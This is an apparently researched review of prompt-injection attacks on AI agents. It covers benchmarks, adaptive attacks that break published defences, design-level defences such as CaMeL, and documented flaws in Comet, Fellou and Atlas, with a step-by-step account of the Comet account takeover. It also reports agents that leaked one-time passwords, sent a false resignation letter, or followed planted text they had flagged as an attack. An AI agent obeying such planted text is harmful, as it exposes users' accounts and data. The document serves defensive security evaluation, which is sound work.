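In a smaller test of Astra, OpenAI gave agents a task in a browser with no internet connection and left a simulated message board in the browser's local cache. Messages on the board encouraged agents to reveal private information or approve access they shouldn't. OpenAI groups this with its tests of communication between agents, but the set-up is close to an indirect prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed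 the instructions. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to bring out the unwanted behaviour. If it used Sol for those revisions, the comparison favours Astra.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5. The result is impressive but covers only 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample of what agents encounter, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The headline is also stronger than Anthropic's other result for Opus 5 supports. In Gray Swan's test, attacks still succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

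The result for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Gray Swan's public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Argon had the lowest failure rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 64.7% of the time. A company that builds an agent on an open model may thus face a much greater risk than these developers' figures for their own models suggest.

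Small differences at the top of the ranking mean little. Opus 5's 2.0% and Argon's 2.3% may come from different attacks, since Gray Swan lists results for version 2.0 of its benchmark, while the published figures for Astra and Opus 5 are from earlier in the year. OpenAI's summary also combines coding, tool use and computer use, which can hide a weakness in one of them. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, for example, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 tries, while on a graphical interface it succeeded on the first try 17.8% of the time.

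### How far to trust the tests

The organisations that design these tests often have a stake in the results. Anthropic proposed the Arena competition, and attacks succeeded least often against its models. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. This doesn't show that anyone skewed the results. The organisers gave the models random names so that entrants didn't know which one they were attacking, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the attack success rate for a model and the number of people who attacked it.

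Training on competition attacks may be a larger problem. After the competition, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, but a developer that trains on thousands of attacks from one competition may do better on attacks from the next, especially when the same experienced people take part. The benchmark attacks are also fixed, so nobody has rewritten them to exploit a new model's weaknesses.

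The security company PromptArmor tests models on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* claims to present the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan also reports a 2.5% attack success rate against that model. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Still, if its attacks work as described, a low attack success rate on Gray Swan's test doesn't mean that a model will resist attacks in a long office task.

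An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Google's Chrome team tried to prevent this by building a private copy of the web for testing Chrome's browsing agent. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the agent opens a site's real address, but the software intercepts the connection and returns a synthetic page. In earlier trials, obviously artificial addresses had made agents suspect a test. Such suspicion could make a model seem safer than it is, because an agent that expects a trick may look harder for one.

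Government institutes could provide a more independent check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored the Arena and helped design its scenarios, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on the scenarios and scoring. The results are partly theirs, although Gray Swan ran the competition and wrote the paper. Both institutes also received the complete set of attacks, including attacks on closed models that rival developers haven't seen. The closed-model attacks could make a demanding test, because attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also beat the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

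## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark are static, meaning testers reuse them unchanged against every model or defence. An adaptive attack is one redesigned to beat a particular defence.

Suppose the marketplace starts deleting any product description that contains orders to shopping agents. The kettle seller's planted passage disappears, and the defence would pass every test that reuses this passage. But the seller can see that the passage is gone and may replace it with a false claim about the kettle's price, which the defence would miss because it contains no order.

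### What a sound test needs

A static test measures the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks. As with pop-ups, a determined attacker may find one that works far more often than the average. Testers can't try every attack, so the success rate of the best one they find is only a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve. A low rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the search was poor. Readers can judge which is more likely only if the testers report how many tries the attacker had and what the attacker saw after each one.

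In a test, the attacker should also know how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the agent read. If the agent still makes any of the same tool calls, MELON flags them as caused by planted text. An automated attacker given no information about this design succeeded in 76% of cases against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. When given full details of the design, it found texts that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded in 95% of cases.

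A defence must also leave the agent able to work, and a weak measure of utility can hide the damage. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) re-examined StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a language model to ignore instructions in its data. The original evaluations used a judge model to compare the defended model's answers with those of an older model. The defended model won about as often as the undefended one, but two models can both beat a weak opponent even if one is worse. Jia and colleagues instead scored the answers from 0 to 1 against correct ones on seven language tasks. The undefended model scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48.

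Tests also need to vary the attacker's goals. StruQ's developers mostly tested whether an attacker could make the model print one fixed phrase, and reported a score of 0.04 for an attack that uses the model's parameters to choose its words. When Jia and colleagues gave the attacker many different goals, the same type of attack scored 0.80, and it scored 1.00 after they adapted it to the way StruQ marks instructions. Most of the increase therefore came from varying the goals. Against SecAlign, the score rose from a reported 0 to 0.24 with varied goals and to 0.46 with adaptation. The new scores are based on only 50 cases, but the changes for StruQ are too large to be due to chance.

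Some defences leave the model alone and add a detector that flags suspicious content. A detector can make two kinds of mistake, so a test has to report both rates:

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\text{clean items flagged}}{\text{clean items}},\qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{contaminated items passed}}{\text{contaminated items}}.$$

Some papers report only the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector ranks contaminated items above clean ones but doesn't show whether its threshold for flagging items is set correctly. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, had a respectable AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of the clean items. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC on a different benchmark but missed 69% of the attacks.

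Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem for agents because they read so much. If a detector independently flags 1% of clean items, an agent that reads 50 clean items during a task has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

Lastly, an attack must not be able to pass the success test without succeeding. An automated attacker optimises its score, even if the score does not measure real success. When Nasr and colleagues trained one against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. The attacker's text can also mislead a language model that reads it to judge the results. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand. A program that examines the agent's actions or the final state of the computer is harder to mislead.

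### Twelve defences and four ways to search

In a study published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

They tested eight of the defences on agents that call tools, using tasks from AgentDojo:

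- **Changes to the prompt:** Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- **Training:** Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **A hidden check:** MELON.

They tested the other four on text alone. StruQ and Data Sentinel are defences against prompt injection, while RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. None of the 12 tests involved screenshots, so the results apply to computer-use agents only by analogy.

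The researchers searched for attacks in four ways. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the responses and uses the best texts to write new ones. The first method uses the model's parameters to work out which words to change. The second gives a language model the published description of the defence and trains it to write better attacks. In the third, a language model rewrites the most promising texts, with up to 800 queries per case. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000.

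The third method produced the most detailed results for agents. The table covers 80 attack cases, while utility is the share of all AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack:

| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
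| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to this model would have scored perfectly in a static test. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model. Meta-SecAlign had a similar gap, with success rates of 5% for the static attack and 96% for the adaptive one.

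PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the agent's utility almost in half. It may stop attacks partly because it blocks so much ordinary content. Nasr and colleagues point out that PIGuard might lose its advantage if its developers reduced false alarms to a practical level.

Nasr and colleagues also conclude that changes to the prompt offer no more robustness than having no defence. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The difference of about 22 cases out of 80 is probably more than chance, though the search ran only once per case and its results vary between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

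The attacker in these tests could write a separate text for each combination of user request and attacker goal, and when it faced a detector, it saw the detector's confidence score after every try. The kettle seller would rarely have either advantage, so the high success rates don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. They do refute the claim that these defences reduce the risk to near zero.

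A defence may still increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In one task from the competition, MELON reduced the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. But entrants found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models tested. An attacker who needs only one working text may accept 28 times as many attempts, while a careless one may give up.

People also found attacks that the automated search missed. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred entrants against a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

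### Training Gemini to resist

Google DeepMind ran similar tests while developing its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants text in an email or calendar entry to steal private information, such as a passport number, from the user's conversation with Gemini. The attacker needs a single text that works across many conversations the attacker has never seen, which is harder than writing a new text for each one. An attack succeeds only if the model calls a function that sends out the correct information.

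Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with three automated attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the attack adapted to the defence did at least as well as the same attack developed against an undefended model. In the other eight, it did worse. They suspect that some defences mislead the attack's search without being any harder to break. Tests should therefore include non-adaptive attacks as well as adaptive ones, because a real attacker can use either.

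They then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% for the old model to 18% for the new one. If they had stopped there, Shi and colleagues write, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 did much better:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
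|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over natural-language texts | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model proposes texts and another criticizes them | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random word fragments | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The paper reports that the attack success rate fell by about 47% on average, but this is in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Averaging over methods also makes the training look more protective than it was, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The best method's success rate roughly halved for email and hardly changed for the calendar. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so some of the protection may not carry over to unfamiliar tools.

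A much simpler defence worked best. After the agent had read the untrusted text, the researchers added a warning not to reveal private information. With this warning, the tree search's success rate in the calendar test was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the untrusted text, helped much less in tests with attacks that had not been adapted.

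This is a good result for a warning, but it depends on the warning naming the harm the attacker intends. A warning about private information would not stop an agent from buying the wrong kettle. It could also stop an agent from doing what its user wants, such as giving a passport number to an airline.

### Defences for agents that use a screen

The studies of multimodal agents described earlier also tested defences, mostly against attacks developed without those defences in mind:

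| Study | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Warning prompts | Failed to stop the attacks |
| Wu and colleagues | Paraphrasing | Success rate fell from 31% to 27.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Consistency check on captions | Success rate near zero, but up to 38% if the attacker also targets the check |
| *EIA* | Warning prompts | No effect |
| *EIA* | VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Did not flag the altered pages |
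| *RedTeamCUA* | Best detector tested | Found 30% of the planted texts |
| *RedTeamCUA* | User confirmation in Operator | Success rate of 7.6%, compared with 30.9% when the user approved everything |

Paraphrasing has a model reword untrusted text to try to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. If the rates Wu and colleagues report cover all 200 of their tasks, it stopped only seven more attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paraphrasing probably had little effect because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a false product description still misleads the agent.

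The check on captions did far better until the attacker also targeted it, a weakness it shares with the evaluators in the same study.

Warning prompts may have failed against *EIA* because an agent that picks the wrong field sees no suspicious instruction to refuse. VirusTotal scans for malicious software, so it could easily miss a page that is dangerous only to an agent.

The detector in *RedTeamCUA* missed 70% of the planted texts even though nobody had rewritten them to avoid it. Attackers who could test their texts against the detector would probably evade it more often, given what happened to PromptGuard and Protect AI.

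Only user confirmation reduced attack success by a large factor without relying on a model to recognize the attack. Real users, however, probably fall somewhere between the careful user behind the 7.6% rate and the one who approves everything, and may become less careful if the agent interrupts them often. If a user checks a fraction *v* of requests carefully and approves the rest, a rough estimate is

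$$\text{success rate}\approx 7.6\%\times v+30.9\%\times(1-v).$$

A user who checks half of the requests would then face a success rate of about 19%. The estimate is crude because each attack in these figures had three runs to succeed. It also assumes that careful users can tell what they are approving, which may not be true of an attack like *EIA*. A request to enter the recipient's name in the name field looks harmless even if the field belongs to the attacker.

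### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the agent and to limit the damage. The simplest way is to restrict the agent's permissions. If the user gives the shopping agent a prepaid card with £40 on it, the agent can't spend more than £40 on that card, whatever the seller writes. This holds against adaptive attackers as long as they can't change the permission. But the agent needs permission to buy a kettle, so a seller could still deceive it into buying a bad one within the limit.

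A more ambitious design separates planning from untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the kettle, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and writes a short program. The program searches the shop, reads the price and capacity of each kettle, picks the cheapest suitable one and buys it.
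2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. Whenever the program needs information from a page, the interpreter asks a separate, quarantined model to extract it. This model can return a price, but it can't add steps to the program.
4. Before each action, the interpreter can apply a security policy. It keeps track of where each value came from and who may receive it, so a policy could stop it from sending the user's address to a stranger.

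The guarantee follows from the order of events. If *P* is the planning model, *g* the user's request and *s* whatever the pages contain, the plan is π = *P*(*g*), and

$$\text{actions}(\pi,s)\subseteq A(\pi)\quad\text{for every } s,$$

where *A*(π) is the set of actions in the plan. The seller controls part of *s*, but *s* has no influence on π. If no step in the plan sends an email, no product description can make the agent send one. This property, called control-flow integrity, doesn't depend on recognizing attacks, so an adaptive attacker can't get around it with better wording.

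The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and the planner never sees untrusted content. It also does not protect the data. The seller can still make the quarantined model report that a £60 kettle costs £20, and the program will then buy it. Security policies can block some harmful uses of false data, but someone has to write them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that no automatic method exists for deriving them.

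Some tasks don't fit this design. When a user asks an agent to follow the installation instructions on a web page, the steps come from the untrusted page, so the planner can't write them in advance unless it already knows them. *RedTeamCUA* uses tasks of this kind. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their test cases, but they note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

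### Why screens are harder than structured tools

A tool that sends an email has named fields for the recipient, subject and text, so a policy can check the recipient before the email goes out. An agent that works through a screen may send the same email by clicking at certain coordinates, and clicking there on another page could do something quite different. Foerster and colleagues therefore left security policies out when they adapted CaMeL to computer use.

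This also weakens the guarantee. The planner hasn't seen the screen, so it can only write a step such as "find the search box and click it". The quarantined model supplies the coordinates, and the plan in effect allows a click anywhere on the screen. The attacker can't add a click, but may be able to control where a planned click lands.

Planning is also harder, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen. The browser may be closed, a cookie notice may cover the page, or a click may have no effect. In the version by Foerster and colleagues, the plan repeatedly queries the quarantined model about what is on the screen, compares the answer with what the planner expected, and follows one of several prepared branches. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's structured tools.

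They measured the loss of utility on OSWorld, the simulated desktop. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks by itself. When Claude served only as the quarantined model, the system completed 31 of those 109 tasks (28%) on the first try and 62 (57%) in at least one of five tries. The paper emphasizes the 57%, but a user would get that success rate only if something could identify the successful attempt. Repeated attempts could also repeat actions such as purchases. However, the comparison favours Claude working alone, because it includes only tasks Claude had already solved, and Claude might not solve all of them again.

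UI-TARS, a much smaller model, lost less performance. It completed 60 of 339 tasks by itself, while the isolated version completed 51 on the first try and 77 in at least one of three tries. The improvement of up to 19% that Foerster and colleagues report for small models compares those three tries with one. The isolated version also used a separate planning model, and the results depended more on the planner than on the model that processed the screen. Better planners may therefore reduce this loss.

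Foerster and colleagues also attacked their own system, assuming that the attacker knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan. They called these attacks branch steering because they push the agent into a branch of the plan that suits the attacker. In one, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step to find and close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The planner's instructions include a standard routine for cookie notices, which lets it handle them but also makes its behaviour easy to predict.

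The researchers tried two extra checks. The first compared the proposed click with the page's code. It detected simple image advertisements but failed when the advertiser could supply code, because the fake notice then appeared in the page's code as a cookie notice. The second asked another model to look at the screenshot, but that model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking ordinary tasks. An altered image also defeated both checks by making the quarantined model click the wrong link on a medical site and give a plausible reason for it. That image was made for one page and one open model whose parameters the attacker had, so the result doesn't show how often the checks would fail.

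These attacks are still more limited than an ordinary prompt injection. The attacker can only misuse steps that the plan already contains, and more specific harms require more false answers from the quarantined model. Redirecting a click on a cookie notice takes one false answer. Diverting a bank transfer would take several coordinated ones, during a task in which the user had asked for a transfer.

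## Attacks on deployed agents

The experiments and competitions show what attackers could do to an agent under chosen conditions. Evidence about agents already in use comes from researchers who attack released products and publish the flaws, security teams that search live websites for instructions aimed at AI systems, and victims or companies that sometimes report losses. A researcher's attack proves that one version of a product can fail, and a web search shows what instructions people are planting, but only a loss traced to its cause shows that an attack reached a user and worked.

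### Flaws in released products

Comet is an AI browser made by Perplexity. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed how one Reddit comment could let a stranger take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it, and the attack then ran as follows:

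1. The user opened the Reddit page and clicked Comet's button for summarizing it.
2. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request.
3. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
4. It started a new login, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password.
5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
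6. It posted the address and the password as a reply to the comment.

The user did nothing after the first click. Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's data, but this rule gave no protection because the agent had the user's access to every site.

Perplexity released an incomplete fix two days after Brave reported the flaw. A later test suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published its account, but further testing showed that the flaw still wasn't fully fixed. Like most demonstrations, Brave's includes no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the attack worked.

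Two months later, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, attacked Comet through its feature that lets users screenshot a page and ask about it. They wrote instructions in faint blue on yellow, which a person would probably miss but the software could read. The faint text in *EIA* worked similarly. The same post describes a flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to the attacker's page for the attack to work. Willison (2025), who writes about AI security, noted that the post left it unclear whether either company had fixed its flaw.

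*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI found some of the flaws in its Atlas browser. It used an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to look for weaknesses before criminals found them. In one internal demonstration, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the next version of the agent against such attacks.

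According to Fortune (2025), an outsider demonstrated a different weakness in Atlas soon after its release, using a web page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard. If the agent clicked one, the link would replace whatever the user had copied, and the user might later paste the link without noticing. The attack doesn't require the model to follow any planted instruction.

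The people who look for these flaws have their own reasons. Brave's researchers disclosed that the company was building a browsing agent when it examined Comet. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib credits their work with influencing how OpenAI released Atlas. OpenAI announced its resignation-letter attack together with the update meant to stop it. Researchers also rarely publish failed attacks, so a product that many people have examined may look less secure than one nobody has tried to break.

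### Thirty-six documented cases

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of such attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, with 36 cases dated from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets planted text into the model's context, overcomes the model's refusals, explores the system, makes the attack persist into later sessions, sends it new instructions, spreads it to other systems and finally does the damage. An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases goes through more than five.

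The attacks have become more elaborate. According to the paper's summary table, none of the three cases from 2023 covers four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from the final period. The table therefore has 22 such cases, although the abstract gives 21 and the introduction 15. The trend is clear under any of these counts, but it describes published research better than crime. Researchers get little credit for repeating an old attack, so they have a reason to add stages. Products also gained memory and more tools over the same period, which made longer attacks possible.

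According to the paper's references, half of its 36 cases come from three sources. Security researcher Johann Rehberger accounts for 12, PromptArmor for three, and work co-written by Ben Nassi, an author of the paper, for three. These cases reflect the interests of the people who found them, and a different group of equally skilled researchers might have found other weaknesses in other products.

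Only one of the 36 attacks arrived as an image, which contained hidden words for GPT-4V to read. The others arrived mostly as text in places such as web pages, emails, calendar invitations and code repositories. None of the attacks used an image optimised against a model's parameters, as the laboratory experiments did. The table is incomplete, however. It omits a 2025 attack by the security company Trail of Bits, cited elsewhere in the paper, that exploited the way production AI systems resize images.

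### Instructions on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for prompt injections that people have planted online. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

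Most of these have little to do with robbing users. Some injections have more than one aim, so the categories overlap:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
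| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Injections in web pages usually target programs that collect pages in bulk. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

Many of these instructions would never reach a computer-use agent. About half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display, so they appear in neither a screenshot nor an accessibility tree. Of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, only 236 were visible when the researchers loaded the pages, though 1,583 could no longer be found by then.

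Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They took 100 different injections, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The highest rate, 8.0%, was for small models reading plain text. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

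These figures allow a very rough estimate. If an agent read 1,000 pages chosen at random from the archive and behaved like the models given snapshots, the chance that it would follow a planted instruction would be about

$$1{,}000\times\frac{9{,}676}{1.2\times10^{9}}\times 0.011\approx 0.00009,$$

or 1 in 11,000, and the result would usually be a nuisance. But agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can increase the chance that an agent finds theirs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, one running a payment scam behind fake software documentation and the other imitating a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings before waiting for agents to arrive. The calculation also treats summarizing as a stand-in for acting, although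 a full agent might be more or less easily misled.

The search method is biased toward crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections try to replace the AI system's task outright, but many of their search phrases are wordings of that kind of instruction. These phrases would not catch a false claim about a product or a refund policy. The survey would also miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents, and it includes little from social media or pages behind a login.

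Google searched Common Crawl with a similar list of phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to sort the matches. Its April 2026 report describes pranks, search-ranking tricks, attempts to keep AI systems away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few signs of attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown.

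A March 2026 survey by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account. It describes attackers as actively using these methods in attacks and presents 12 cases from live sites. Some try to make an agent buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The most elaborate is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contains 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, using invisible text, several languages and various encodings. At least one attempt is drawn as an image, which text-recognition software might read.

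Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by its author's intent, because it can seldom see whether an attack worked. A line telling AI systems to delete their database therefore counts as critical even if no system has ever obeyed it. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the aims Unit 42 recorded, but some of those cases may come from site owners annoyed by scrapers. Unit 42 puts attempts to bypass content moderation at 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect these attacks, as do other companies that publish such surveys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a similar collection from the security company Forcepoint, with aims that include fraud and the theft of access keys.

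Instructions to AI systems aren't always attacks. Unit 42's report opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

### Traced losses

None of the three web surveys identifies a victim. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement got past a deployed ad checker.

In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real-world financial impact of promptware. Freysa was a public game that invited people to try, and the winning message was the 482nd attempt. The attacker wrote to the agent directly, so this was a direct prompt injection. The case shows that an agent can be persuaded to give away money, but no unsuspecting user lost any through a web page or an email.

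Two other examples in the paper are harder to assess. The first is the theft of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from a trading agent called AIXBT in March 2025. One of the paper's news sources attributes the loss to unauthorized access to the agent's dashboard, which sounds more like an ordinary break-in. The second involves tests of ChatGPT's search tool. A note in the reference list links hidden web text to a documented cryptocurrency theft, but the main table records only manipulated output, and the paper gives no details of the theft.

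Losses from attacks may be badly undercounted. If an agent still finishes the user's task during an attack, as some did in *RedTeamCUA*, the user might never suspect anything. A company that discovers the attack can often fix the problem without telling anyone. Agents' activity logs would be the best evidence, but the companies that hold them have little reason to publish their failures. The small number of losses traced to attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed.

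### Observed and assumed attackers

Five of these cases are easier to compare with laboratory studies when each is described using the fields of a threat model. Only the last of the five comes from an actual attacker.

| Case | Attacker controls | Knowledge of the user | Knowledge of the model | Carrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, page summary | One Reddit comment | Assumes a Perplexity account and an open Gmail login | No parameters; can test the product | Hidden text | The agent posted the user's email address and one-time password |
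| Comet, screenshot | Part of a page | Assumes the user will ask about a screenshot | No parameters; can test the product | Faint words in an image | The agent followed the planted instructions |
| Fellou | A whole page | Assumes the user will send the agent there | No parameters; can test the product | Visible text | The agent followed the planted instructions |
| Atlas, planted email | One email | Assumes a routine task involving the inbox | OpenAI attacked its own agent | Text | The agent sent a resignation letter |
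| Glasses advertisement | A whole page | Expects an AI system that reviews advertisements | No sign of any | Hidden text, with at least one version drawn as a picture | No confirmed success |

Unlike the attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiment, none of these attackers reads the user's request. They rely on knowing what a product is for and on habits that many users share, such as staying logged in to email. *EIA* and *RedTeamCUA* assume attackers have similar knowledge. However, an attacker who intercepts requests might leave no public trace, so these cases don't rule out such attacks.

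The evidence on access supports both sides of the dispute over how much of a page an attacker can control. The first Comet attack used only a single comment, but most planted instructions on the live web come from people who control the whole site. These people rarely appear to be targeting an individual user's agent, though the scam advertiser and the people behind the Zscaler campaigns also controlled whole sites and had worse intentions. The kettle seller has real counterparts too, since Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections that promote content or products.

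No attacker in the table needed a model's parameters, and none used an optimised image. The searches of live sites are weak evidence about images, because Khodayari and colleagues and Google looked for suspicious text and would not have noticed a photograph with altered pixels. The absence of optimised images from the 36 cases is more informative, because the researchers behind those cases could use any method, and written instructions usually achieved their goals with less work. Attackers might turn to optimised images if text stopped working.

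Real attackers also seem to put in less effort than laboratory ones. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in their data. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection in that copy. One page held 24 versions of the glasses advertisement, which suggests that its writer was guessing at what might work. Automated attackers in tests of defences, by contrast, can make hundreds of queries and learn from each reply. A defence that stops today's planted text may therefore have faced only weak attacks.

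The demonstrations go further than the laboratory tests in covering attacks that can persist. Brodt and colleagues' table marks 17 of the 36 attacks as able to persist beyond the first response. In most of these, the text stays in an inbox or document until the agent reads it again, but six are marked as reaching long-term memory, where planted text can influence every later session. Chu's survey found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so the published success rates are almost no guide to how well such attacks work.
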